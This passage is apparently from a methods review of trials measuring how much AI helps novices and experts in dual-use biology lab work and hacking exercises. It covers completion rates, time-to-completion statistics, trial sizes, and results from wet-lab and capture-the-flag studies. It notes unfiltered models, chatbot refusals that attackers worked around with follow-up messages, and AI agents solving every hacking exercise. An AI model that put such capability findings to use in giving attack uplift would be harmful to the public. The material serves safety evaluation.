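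The problem is worse when nobody finishes without AI, because the infinite ratio that would flag a new capability can arise by chance. Zero finishers out of ten doesn't show that the task is impossible without AI, since a true completion rate as high as 26% would still produce none about one time in twenty. If the true rate were 5% in both groups, so that AI made no difference, a trial with ten people in each would have at least one finisher with AI and none without it about 24% of the time. An infinite ratio can therefore be a reason to run a larger trial, but it isn't enough by itself to establish a new capability.

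High baselines cause the opposite problem, because they cap the ratio. If a fifth of people finish without AI, the ratio of completion rates can't exceed 5, even if everyone finishes with AI. Vaccaro and colleagues give a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that a safety study should be able to detect. Even the tripling in the worked example would be below that threshold. Reporting both completion rates and their difference alongside the ratio would avoid most of these misreadings.

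### Setting the cut-off and the main outcome

The saving in the worked example depends heavily on when the trial stops. With a cut-off of six hours, both restricted means are 5.4 hours, so AI appears to save no time. With a cut-off of seven hours the saving is 0.1 hours, and with eight it is 0.4 hours. If the trial had continued to twelve hours and nobody else had finished, the saving would have been 2.0 hours.

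For planning a trial, Royston and Parmar suggest the cut-off that needs the fewest participants. In a design based on an ovarian cancer trial, this was about 4.3 years if the treatment's benefit faded and 7.5 years if it lasted, and moving it by a year either way made little difference. They also acknowledge the temptation to pick whichever cut-off gives the most significant result.

In a safety trial, it is better to base the cut-off on the attacker's real deadline, even if a later cut-off would produce a clearer result. When nobody knows that deadline, researchers can publish the whole curve and let readers choose their own cut-off.

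Researchers also have to choose a single main outcome before the trial starts. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls for this, and for reporting the original analysis as well if the analysis later changes. In the worked example, a team that chose its main outcome afterwards could report that AI tripled the success rate, saved 24 minutes or nearly doubled the time taken.

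### Milestones

When few people finish a task, much of the information comes from the intermediate steps. Practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues recommended measuring sub-tasks for this reason. Hong and colleagues set one milestone in advance for each laboratory task, but found that the milestones came too late to distinguish people who had made good early progress from those who had made hardly any. They then divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps.

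Repeated scoring can also show when AI stops helping. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes collecting data throughout the work to find which phase models help with most, when their help levels off, and when, if ever, they make novices perform worse.

Timing the steps separately can bring back the bias that comes from counting only finishers. Only people who complete the third step start the fourth, and AI may have helped weaker people get that far. Researchers can avoid this by timing each milestone from the start of the trial and keeping everyone in the calculation. Even then, reaching a milestone sooner doesn't guarantee an earlier finish if a later step is a bottleneck.

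### How many people a trial needs

The tripling of completions in the worked example is weaker evidence than it looks. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in AI's favour would still occur by chance about one time in twelve. The restricted mean is even less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly two hours saved to one and a half hours lost.

A standard approximation gives the number of people needed to detect a difference:

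people per group = k × (variance without AI + variance with AI) ÷ difference²

The constant k depends on how much error the researchers accept. It is 10.5 if they accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when AI has no effect and want a 90% chance of detecting the effect if it is real (the trial's "power"). The formula then gives about 27 people per group for a rise in completions from 20% to 60%, and about 590 per group for the saving of 0.4 hours.

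Comparing restricted means doesn't always take more people than the standard test based on hazards. When a treatment's benefit came early and then faded, one of Royston and Parmar's designs needed 328 patients with restricted means and 389 with the standard test. In the worked example, though, AI helps only in the last two hours, so the extra finishers save little time before the cut-off. A trial that expects late gains should probably make completion its main outcome or run for longer.

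Recommendations on acceptable error rates conflict. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that overlooking dangerous uplift is worse than a false alarm, so they keep the 5% limit on false alarms and ask for 95% power. The guidelines instead set the false-alarm limit at 0.5% for new claims about AI's effects, because false results could set bad precedents in a young field. Meeting both standards would raise k to 19.8 and the number of people needed per group from 27 to about 50.

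The first argument seems stronger for deciding how heavily to guard a model, since a developer can remove a safeguard that proves unnecessary more easily than it can undo a catastrophe. The conflict is also milder than it appears from the numbers, because statistical evidence in the guidelines ranges from "suggestive" to "very strong", and a developer can reasonably act on suggestive evidence.

Most trials are too small by either standard. The guidelines suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when earlier studies don't provide a better estimate. Detecting an effect of that size at the 0.5% significance threshold, with the conventional 80% power, takes roughly 170 to 300 people per group. The median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed had 110 participants in total. Testing whether AI helps novices more than experts takes about four times as many people as testing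 whether it helps at all.

Planning also requires guessing how many people will finish without AI. Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of participants would complete the core laboratory tasks without AI and 40.4% with it, so they needed about 75 people per group. Far fewer finished than they expected, and they later calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They suggest larger pilot studies or longer trials.

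A small trial that finds no significant difference therefore doesn't show that AI is harmless. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests, in which researchers state beforehand how large an effect would matter and then check whether the data rule it out. If a saving of one hour would matter, the confidence interval in the worked example is far too wide to rule it out.

### Fast work and good work

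The simplest way to keep quality comparable is to set a standard and stop the clock only when the work meets it. Hong and colleagues let people submit as often as they liked, and staff who didn't know which group a sample came from checked it against fixed criteria. Someone who fails three times and passes on the fourth is timed to the fourth submission, so submitting poor work early doesn't shorten their recorded time.

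A fixed standard doesn't capture differences in quality above it, which could matter if one result barely works and another works every time. The guidelines therefore also recommend scoring quality with the same criteria in both groups, recording active and idle time, and checking whether people traded quality for speed.

### Learning to use the tool

Someone who has never used a chatbot may spend the first hours learning how to ask for help. That could produce curves like those in the worked example, with no benefit until hour six. A six-hour trial would then miss an advantage that a practised user might have from the start.

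One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a complete beginner might show little uplift and then succeed at the same task after six months of practice. Another distinguished how well people perform with AI now from how well they would perform with the same model after a few years of getting better at using AI, which studies often conflate. Release decisions depend on this later performance, particularly if the developer can't withdraw the model, but most trials measure current performance.

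Training narrows the gap. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training in using AI before assigning the groups, and still thought more might have been needed. Under the guidelines, researchers should measure familiarity with AI before assignment and balance the groups on it. They could then report separate curves for experienced users, which would better indicate what a determined attacker could do.

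### A control group that keeps changing

If three of the ten people in the worked example's control group secretly used AI, and it gave them the same 60% chance of finishing, the group's expected completion rate would rise from 20% to 32% and the ratio would fall from 3 to 1.9. Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that to prevent this, they use restricted laptops, block websites and keep the groups apart. Paying people for success makes them behave more like motivated attackers, but it also gives the control group a reason to cheat.

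Some of these practitioners remove cheaters from the data, sometimes after offering amnesty to anyone who confesses. This is risky because people who are stuck have the most reason to cheat, so removing cheaters leaves a stronger control group than the original. The guidelines call for a main analysis that keeps everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, followed by a separate estimate for people who followed the rules. The main analysis will understate AI's effect if many people cheat, but at least the direction of the error is usually clear.

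The AI can also change during a trial. One practitioner described a model that began refusing more requests after an update, when the earlier version was no longer available. If everyone gets the update at once, the comparison between groups remains fair, but the result no longer describes a single model. Practitioners want developers to keep a fixed version available until a study ends.

What counts as "without AI" changes over several years, which one practitioner called a "boiling frog" problem. Suppose five successive trials each compare a new model with the previous year's tools, and each measures a speed-up ratio of 1.3. No single result looks alarming, but together they multiply to 3.7. Comparing every model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a stated year, would show the total.

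Results can go out of date within months. RAND's hacking trial ended in January 2026. By June, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) had reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that AI systems available in April had made such attacks possible for far more people.

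## Randomised trials in biology

In the largest public laboratory trial of AI uplift, novices with AI were no more likely to finish the main tasks than novices without it, but they finished one of the tasks about six days sooner. The trial therefore allows a rare comparison of what pass/fail scoring and timing detect in the same people. Most other biology studies score written answers or plans and use time only as a limit.

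### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups could work in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The AI group could use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests.

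The five tasks were accurate pipetting, growing cells (cell culture), assembling DNA (molecular cloning), producing a virus and measuring RNA. Together they resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but they used harmless materials and were done as separate exercises, so nobody went through the whole process. Staff set a goal for each task but gave no instructions. Participants had to work out their own methods and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

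Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues chose completion of three core tasks (cell culture, cloning and virus production) as the main outcome. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it.

| Task | Completed without AI | Completed with AI | Cut-off | Restricted mean time without AI | Restricted mean time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% | 53 days | 14.5 days | 11.3 days |
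| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 53 days | 39.3 days | 33.3 days |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 44 days | 41.8 days | 42.2 days |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 39 days | 37.0 days | 35.6 days |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 23 days | 22.9 days | 22.1 days |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 53 days | 51.9 days | 52.0 days |

The restricted means count non-finishers at the cut-off, and the cut-offs differ because staff opened the tasks on different dates.

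None of the differences in completion is statistically significant. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* interprets the main result as giving some confidence that there was no large effect. That seems fair if "large" means multiplying the completion rate by more than about two and a half. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.6, so the data are consistent with anything from AI cutting the completion rate by about three quarters to AI raising it from 6.6% to about 17%.

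After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model to get a more sensitive estimate. The estimated effect of AI on a typical task of this kind was 1.4 times as many completions, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.6. For the three core tasks together, the estimated ratio was 1.3, although slightly fewer people had completed them with AI than without. This estimate can be above 1 because the model also uses results from the tasks on which the AI group did better.

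### Six days sooner on one task

Cell culture is the only task on which the groups' restricted mean times differ significantly. The AI group's mean was 6.02 calendar days shorter (P = 0.02), with an interval from about one day to eleven. At five sessions a week, six calendar days is roughly four sessions, or 17 hours in the laboratory.

On the same task, 69% of the AI group finished, compared with 55% of the others. This difference narrowly missed the usual standard for significance (P = 0.059), even though Hong and colleagues tested only for an improvement, which makes significance easier to reach. They therefore detected an effect on how long people took, but not on how many finished.

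One significant result among six comparisons is not strong evidence, though. If AI made no difference and the comparisons were independent, there would be about an 11% chance of at least one P value of 0.02 or less. The time analyses were also exploratory. But people with AI also needed fewer attempts at cell culture, with a median of three against four, and were ahead on most of the other measures of progress, which makes a real effect more likely.

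The size of the speed-up depends on how it is calculated. Dividing the restricted means gives a factor of 1.18, while dividing the median completion times (31 days with AI and 45 without) gives 1.45. The second figure is much less certain than it looks, because barely half the people without AI finished at all, and their median could be anything from 35 days to beyond the end of the trial.

Part of the six-day difference comes from the additional people who finished, so it doesn't mean that the same people each worked six days faster. If AI's only effect had been to enable another 13.6% of the group to finish halfway through the trial, the restricted mean would still have fallen by 3.6 days.

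Hong and colleagues treat time to completion as a measure of how efficiently people managed their whole workload, rather than how fast they did each task, because participants worked on several tasks in parallel. Suppose two people each need ten sessions for cell culture and ten for cloning. One does all the cell culture first and finishes it in the tenth session, while the other alternates between the tasks and finishes it in the nineteenth. The second person appears to take almost twice as long on cell culture, even though both work at the same speed.

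People with AI could therefore have finished cell culture sooner by neglecting something else, but there is little sign that they did. They completed slightly fewer cloning tasks, but more of them reached the intermediate milestone in cloning (29% against 24%), and a larger share of them started tasks overall.

Participants in this trial could not attempt virus production until they had finished cell culture, so finishing early also left more time for virus production. Six days is about a seventh of the 39 days available for that task. More people completed it with AI (18%) than without (12%), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

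Whether the pipetting results show a significant difference depends on the statistic used. Half the AI group had mastered pipetting after two days and half the other group after three. A log-rank test, which compares the rates at which people finish, found a significant difference (P = 0.016), but the restricted means did not differ significantly (P = 0.36). This is likely because about a fifth of each group never succeeded. Each of those people can count for as many as 53 days in the mean, which obscures a saving of one day among the rest.

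Timing adds almost nothing for the three core tasks together. Hardly anyone finished all three, so both restricted means are about 52 days out of a possible 53, and there are too few finishers to compare their speeds.

### Progress short of completion

Because so few people completed the harder tasks, comparing how far they got is more informative. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on all of them except the final step of cloning.

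This result is less decisive than 21 wins in 22 separate contests would be, because anyone who completes the fifth step of a task has already completed the first four. A few capable people can therefore put their group ahead at every step. In a model that accounts for this sequence, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. This is evidence of an effect, but well short of proof for any single task.

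Reaching a step sooner was not always an advantage. In the cloning task, where participants had to request their materials, people with AI submitted their first requests earlier than people without it, but both groups requested the correct materials at similar rates. An evaluator who timed only the first request would have recorded a speed-up, even though some of the earlier requests were wrong.

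Participants' impressions don't match these measurements well. Between the second week and the eighth, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. But the AI group was ahead at nearly every step, so asking people whether AI had sped them up would have been a poor substitute for timing them.

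### What forecasters had expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the outcome before the results were known. They were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report their median forecasts for completing all three core tasks:

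| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The typical forecaster expected AI to more than double the completion rate. Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, mainly because they greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed with only the internet. Only 17 virologists took part, so this finding may not apply to virologists in general.

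Of the 65 people who answered a second survey after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Forecasters also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, a fivefold uplift. Their median estimate for that case was 0.7%, roughly double the earlier 0.3%.

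All these scenarios are stated as completion rates, so they don't show how forecasters would react to a trial in which AI halved the time finishers took but didn't change how many finished. Anyone setting a threshold based on time would need that forecast.

Forecasters expected that if the trial were repeated with newer models, 7% of the AI group would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. These predictions assume slow progress, and later evidence about why the 2025 participants failed gives some reason to think they are too low.

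### Wrong advice and failed attempts

An obvious explanation for the main result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, know-how that people gain through practice and cannot easily get from text. The original data on cloning seemed to support this. Sixty people in the AI group requested materials, and Hong and colleagues recorded 56 as requesting the right ones, but only 12 of those 56 completed the task. It looked as though the other 44 knew what to do but could not do it.

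Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the records for SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, together with researchers at RAND. They found that many participants had requested several sets of materials, of which only some were right. From the laboratory notebooks, they worked out what each person had actually used in their last attempt:

- 27 of the 60 had used the wrong materials.
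- Another four had the right materials but the wrong method.
- The remaining 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore up to 41%, rather than the 21% the original records implied. More than half of the 60 people had failed at a choice they could have made correctly at a computer before touching any equipment. Transcripts of their conversations show that the AI models often gave incorrect advice.

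If all 60 people in the AI group had started with a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. In the group without AI, 14 completed it. This estimate is probably too high, because people who recognised a good plan may also have been better in the laboratory. The figures on plan choice cover only the AI group, so it is unclear whether people without AI made the wrong choice more or less often.

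According to SecureBio's Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered in the trial, and they cope much better with badly worded questions. Both improvements should particularly help novices, who are the least able to notice a wrong answer or ask a precise question. However, cloning is only one of the three core tasks, and better answers to the same questions do not necessarily produce better laboratory results. Measuring how much they help in the laboratory would take another trial.

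New trials are slow compared with the pace of model releases. METR, one of whose researchers helped run this trial, reports that setting it up took four people more than a year and that four new frontier models came out while it was in progress. The cost, $1.9 million, was less of an obstacle. It is between METR's figures for two biology benchmarks, $0.4 million and $2.9 million, and most of it is fixed, so including another model in the same trial adds little to the total.

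METR proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker benchmark tests that developers run on every model. Some models would therefore be in use for months before a trial covered them. METR accepts this delay for models whose safeguards the developer can still tighten, but not for irreversible releases, such as publishing a model's weights.

### A barrier or a delay

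The dispute about tacit knowledge is partly about whether the need for it stops novices who have no teacher or only delays them. If they can acquire a skill by practising for a month, anything that shortens that month matters.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that biosecurity professionals rely too heavily on attackers' lack of laboratory experience. Turner (2026), in *October 2026 links*, quotes their estimate that people can learn many of the relevant skills, including cell culture, in days and become competent within a few weeks of practice. They add that basic laboratory skills alone don't equip someone to develop a weapon.

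The Active Site trial is broadly consistent with this for cell culture. More than half of the people without AI succeeded, with no teacher and only four hours a day in the laboratory, so inexperience delayed these people but didn't stop them. Half of the AI group had succeeded in a little over four weeks.

Cloning and virus production are harder to classify. More than four fifths of each group hadn't completed them when the trial ended, and some of these people may only have needed more time. For cloning, the reanalysis suggests another possibility, that people had enough manual skill but were following a plan that couldn't work. More practice wouldn't help them until they found the error, either themselves or with their AI's help. A longer trial would show how many of those who didn't finish only needed more time.

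### Studies that treat time differently

Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States ran an earlier and much smaller study with ten employees who had no laboratory experience. Some were given OpenAI's o1 reasoning model as well as internet access. All ten attempted the same three-day exercise with harmless bacteria.

Participants on a fixed three-day schedule have little chance to finish days ahead of one another, so a design like this is better suited to studying where people get stuck than to measuring time saved. Ten people are also too few for a reliable comparison. Even if all five people in one group had finished and only two of five in the other, a gap at least that large in the same direction would occur by chance about one time in twelve. The researchers called the study a pilot, and it mainly showed that such studies are feasible but difficult and can take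 months to plan.

Scale AI, which supplies data and tests for AI developers, worked with SecureBio on a study that gave novices far more time than most tests do. They answered difficult biology questions at a computer, with or without AI, and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it.

A generous time limit makes novices less likely to fail only because they ran out of time, so the result is closer to a measure of what they can work out at all. But if AI also cut the time per question, the headline figure would not reflect it.

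The commentary *Novice Uplift?* notes that accuracy was low even with AI, at about 17%, compared with 5% without it. The ratio of those rates is about 3.4, so the published multiple isn't a simple ratio of them. The commentary also objects that participants did no laboratory work, and that the results were noisiest on the only task it considers a test of a capability with both civilian and military uses.

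AI roughly quadrupled accuracy on computer-based questions, whereas in Active Site's study the range for its effect on laboratory tasks had an upper end of only 2.6 times. The two studies used different people, tasks and measures, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of moving into a laboratory. It does mean that the effect on computer-based questions isn't a reliable predictor of the effect on laboratory tasks.

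In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, the AI models often did better alone than novices did with their help. An attacker could therefore let the model do a computer task by itself, which would probably be faster and more accurate. But a person still has to carry out a laboratory experiment, so the relevant measure there is how well the person and model perform together, even though that combination is slower and less accurate.

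OpenAI's January 2024 study of 100 participants recorded both the time they took and the quality of their answers. Hong and colleagues class it with studies of planning and finding information in text, rather than studies of practical work. The models it tested are long out of date, so its results are weak evidence about current risk.

Time is also difficult to interpret when the product is a written answer, such as a plan, because people stop when they think it is good enough, not when it passes a fixed test. AI could make people look faster by leading them to stop early with a mediocre plan, or slower by giving them so many ideas that they keep improving the plan.

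### Experts and models working alone

Developers have also run trials with experts, mostly scoring the quality of written plans, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5. A plan that scores twice as high might save an expert a month of failed experiments, or it might contain extra detail that the expert would have filled in easily.

This gap is awkward because time is the most natural measure for people who can usually finish the task without AI. METR expects trials of expert teams to be substantially harder to run than trials of novices, because experts are harder to recruit, success is harder to define when the research is new, and work closer to a real threat needs stricter oversight. METR recommends starting pilot studies of expert teams now.

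Some recent tests for developers involve no human users. In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, Turner (2026) describes several from OpenAI's safety report on that model. In one, the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In another, designed by the company Sequitur Research, the model completes as much as it can of a simulated laboratory project on harmless organisms.

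OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw experimental data, including failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. Interpreting such data well can save time, since a researcher who understands why an experiment failed can avoid repeating the mistake. But a benchmark score doesn't measure how many days that would save, and a simulation leaves out the time spent waiting for cultures to grow.

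### Waiting for the experiment

Laboratory work involves waits that don't get shorter when AI speeds up desk work. Cells take days to multiply, and in the Active Site trial, participants who sent DNA for checking got the results within 24 hours, whether or not they had AI. These waits limit the total time that faster desk work can save.

The trial's results fit that pattern. People with AI requested their first cloning materials sooner, which is desk work, but the restricted mean time to complete the task was almost identical in the two groups. Waiting is only part of the explanation, since wrong advice would have had the same effect. Waiting and wrong advice also make each other worse, because a mistake made in a minute at the computer can waste days before anybody discovers it.

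An AI system that is right more often may save more time than one that is merely quick. Suppose each attempt at an experiment takes one day of work and one day of waiting. A novice who needs four attempts would then take eight days.

| What AI changes | Attempts | Days per attempt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 2 | 8 days |
| Halves the work in each attempt | 4 | 1.5 | 6 days |
| Halves the number of attempts | 2 | 2 | 4 days |
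| Both | 2 | 1.5 | 3 days |

Even if AI reduced the work in each attempt to nothing, the novice would still wait four days. Halving the number of attempts gives the same total time without speeding up any of the work. The cell culture result may be an example of this, since people with AI needed fewer attempts and AI can't have made the cells grow faster.

AI can save experts less time by preventing failed attempts. An expert who succeeds at the first attempt, with half a day of work and a day of waiting, can save at most the half day. AI could save experts more time in research where they also fail repeatedly, such as work on something nobody has made before. It could save months of waiting by picking out the promising experiments, but a trial that scored only the quality of the expert's written plan would not measure that saving.

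## Human trials and contests in hacking

Hacking exercises run entirely on computers and don't require waiting days for cells to grow, so AI could in principle shorten almost every step. Yet in RAND's trial, which ended in January 2026, AI brought mostly insignificant gains in how many people completed an attack and no significant gain in speed. By June, RAND had reported that newer AI agents could solve every exercise in the trial, each in under an hour.

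### The RAND trial

The UK's AISI commissioned the trial to learn how much AI helps non-expert attackers. From September 2025, Aguirre and colleagues gave 157 people three "capture the flag" exercises, in which they had to retrieve hidden text to prove they had broken into a practice system. Each exercise was a complete attack, divided into a series of questions. Some participants were novices and others had technical training, including a few with a background in cybersecurity. Half of the participants, chosen at random, could use chatbots such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Everyone had eight hours to work on the exercises.

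On the easiest exercise, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Hardly anyone completed the harder exercises, with or without AI. Among participants who finished, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. Neither speed-up is statistically significant, and both may be biased because they include only finishers.

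The trial was too small to settle whether the gains on the easiest exercise were real. If novices made up half the participants, there were about 39 in each group, and the 18-point difference amounts to seven people. If AI truly raised novices' completion rate from 20% to 38%, a trial of that size would have only about a 43% chance of finding a significant difference. To detect a rise from 40% to 45% among technical participants with 90% power, RAND would have needed about 2,000 people per group. The evidence on the harder exercises is firmer, because nearly everyone who had AI still failed.

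Novices gained most on the first questions of each exercise. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. "Execution" uplift would instead help with every step of the attack. Part of this pattern could appear even if AI helped equally throughout, because only the few people who get past the first questions can benefit on the later ones, which makes a gain there hard to detect.

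The two kinds of uplift save different amounts of time over an attacker's career. Suppose a novice needs ten hours to learn the basics and then five hours for each attack.

| What AI halves | Time to complete one attack | Time to complete ten attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 hours | 60 hours |
| Learning the basics | 10 hours | 55 hours |
| Carrying out each attack | 12.5 hours | 35 hours |

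Faster learning speeds up the first attack by a factor of 1.5, but a series of ten by only 1.1. Faster execution speeds up the first attack by a factor of 1.2 and a series of ten by 1.7. A trial in which people attempt something for the first time therefore provides little evidence of how many attacks an experienced criminal could carry out with the same AI.

Onboarding matters more for the number of attackers. Someone who would have given up after an hour may now keep going. RAND therefore recommends that AI developers avoid enabling new would-be attackers and that companies prepare for more persistent ones.

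The chatbots also refused requests from half of the participants with AI, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-up messages, which slowed them down. The trial therefore measured AI with its safeguards on, unlike the Active Site trial in biology, where participants used models without the usual filters. Refusals like these may add only minutes to an attack, so a pass/fail score with an eight-hour limit would often miss their effect. Timing people with the safeguards on and off would show how much delay they cause.

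### The same exercises a few months later

Sperisen and colleagues then gave the exercises to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running two models that were publicly available by April 2026. Their prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and a person intervened only when a process stalled. The agents solved everything, for less than $20 in total. On the harder exercises, the main ways of scoring give these results:

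| Measure | People in the trial, with or without chatbots | Agents available by April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail score | Almost everyone fails | Every exercise solved |
| Average time of finishers | Almost nobody to time | Under an hour |
| Restricted mean time | Close to the time limit in both groups | Under an hour |

Too few people finished here for timing to have given an earlier warning than pass/fail scoring, as with the three core tasks in the Active Site trial. The gains on the first questions were a better clue, though a weak one. RAND recommends focusing measurement on bottleneck tasks, where a little extra help could quickly increase the number of successful attacks.

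Once agents solve everything, the position is reversed, and only time and cost can still distinguish one model from the next.

The change can be time compression or a new capability, depending on the user. For novices facing the harder exercises, it looks like a new capability, since they almost never finished within eight hours and an agent now succeeds in one hour. Nobody knows how many of these novices would eventually have succeeded without AI, perhaps after months of study. If someone spent the full eight hours on one exercise without finishing, the agent's speedup is known only to be more than eightfold.

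Some people finished the easiest exercise without AI, so for them the agent mainly saves time. The same is presumably true of professional hackers on all three exercises. A professional could also attempt far more attacks, because a single agent that needs less than an hour for each could complete at least eight in an eight-hour day. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre saw a similar pattern in real attacks in autumn 2026. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes those attacks as faster and more numerous but not based on new capabilities.

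RAND's researchers operated the agents themselves in the retest, though, so it did not show whether novices could. They infer that anyone who can install Claude Code could get the same results. That is plausible, given how simple the prompts were, but the researchers knew the exercises and could tell a stalled process from a slow one. Some novices might also struggle with the installation, though RAND points out that chatbots can help with that. A trial that randomly assigned novices to use agents would test the inference directly.

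The comparison also changes both the models and the software around them. The 2026 models were newer and acted as agents that could run commands, whereas the 2025 chatbots left the person to carry out the attack. Some of the improvement may come from the agent software. If so, the original trial understated what a well-equipped attacker could already have done in 2025.

Sperisen and colleagues also noticed that one model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had left behind on the target system. An evaluator who doesn't reset the system between runs will therefore record times that are too short. Outside a test, an attacker could gain the same advantage against a company that has only partly repaired the damage from an earlier attack.

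### The NeuroGrid contest

NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest in November 2025, had many more participants than RAND's trial but no random assignment. Hack The Box, a company that runs cybersecurity training and competitions, set 36 challenges at four levels of difficulty. Teams entered either as humans only or with AI agents. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* covers the 958 human-only teams and 120 AI teams that attempted at least one challenge. Of these, 441 human-only teams (46%) and 87 AI teams (about 73%) solved at least one.

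AI teams solved 42.6% of the very easy challenges and 20.1% of the easy ones, compared with 19.1% and 5.9% for human-only teams. Their relative advantage was largest on medium challenges, where their solve rate was 3.89 times the human-only rate, and fell to 2.97 times on hard ones. All the AI teams failed to solve the same three challenges. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32.

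Hack The Box's headline figure is a solve rate 3.2 times as high with AI as without it, but among teams that solved at least one challenge, the average rates were 27% with AI and 16% without, a ratio of 1.7. The two figures cover different groups of teams and are calculated differently. For the larger figure, Hack The Box averaged the ratios for each challenge, which gives a lot of weight to challenges that few people solve. For example, if AI raises the solve rate from 50% to 60% on one challenge and from 1% to 5% on another, the ratios are 1.2 and 5, which average 3.1, but the average solve rate rises only from 25.5% to 32.5%, a ratio of about 1.3.

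Hack The Box reports speed by team rank rather than by challenge difficulty. It uses the median time among the teams that solved each challenge.

| Teams compared | Solve rate with AI ÷ without | Speed with AI ÷ without |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Top 25% | 2.84 | 1.4 to 1.7 |
| Top 10% | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Top 5% | 1.69 | 4.1 |

AI seems to improve solve rates most for ordinary teams and speed most for the best ones. This would make sense if the best teams can solve most of the challenges without AI, because their solve rate would have little room to rise while their times could still fall a long way. A safety test that scored only completion could therefore miss most of what AI does for skilled attackers.

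However, the evidence for the speed advantage is thin. If Hack The Box took the top 5% separately for each kind of team, the factor of 4.1 is based on six AI teams. The overall factor of 1.4 also appears to conflict with Help Net Security's account, in which AI teams were slightly slower on average. Both can be true if a few AI teams were extremely slow, since that raises an average but hardly changes a median. In Hack The Box's *Stop hiring like it's 2025*, the lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower than their human-only counterparts, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops.

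### Why the contest cannot show what AI caused

Teams chose whether to compete with AI, so the two groups may have differed in skill, effort and preparation before the contest began. Such differences could produce the published averages of 16% for human-only teams and 27% for AI teams even if AI had no effect. For example, suppose experienced teams solve 40% of challenges and inexperienced teams solve 10%. The averages would then be 16% and 27% if 20% of human-only teams and 57% of AI teams were experienced.

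The AI teams may have been unusually well prepared. In *Neurogrid CTF*, 0ca (2025) describes entering with BoxPwnr, an autonomous hacking agent, and finishing fifth among the AI teams. The top three could win $50,000 in AI credits, a prize likely to attract people who already had such tools. The bias could also be in the opposite direction if some of the best hackers preferred to compete by hand.

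0ca solved no challenges manually, and only started the agents, monitored them and prompted them to try something else when they stopped without a solution. Other teams may have done much more of the work themselves. The contest combines people working with AI and AI working almost alone, which could affect speed and active human time quite differently.

Comparing teams of the same rank doesn't control for skill, because using AI can change a team's rank. If AI lifts a mediocre team into the top 5%, that team is compared with the best human-only teams. Researchers would need to measure skill before the contest or assign AI at random.

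Hack The Box is more cautious about a later contest, its 2026 competition for corporate security teams. Of the top 25 teams, 17 had at least one account for an AI agent, but Hack The Box acknowledges in *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* that this doesn't prove the agents caused the stronger results. Good teams may be quicker to adopt new tools.

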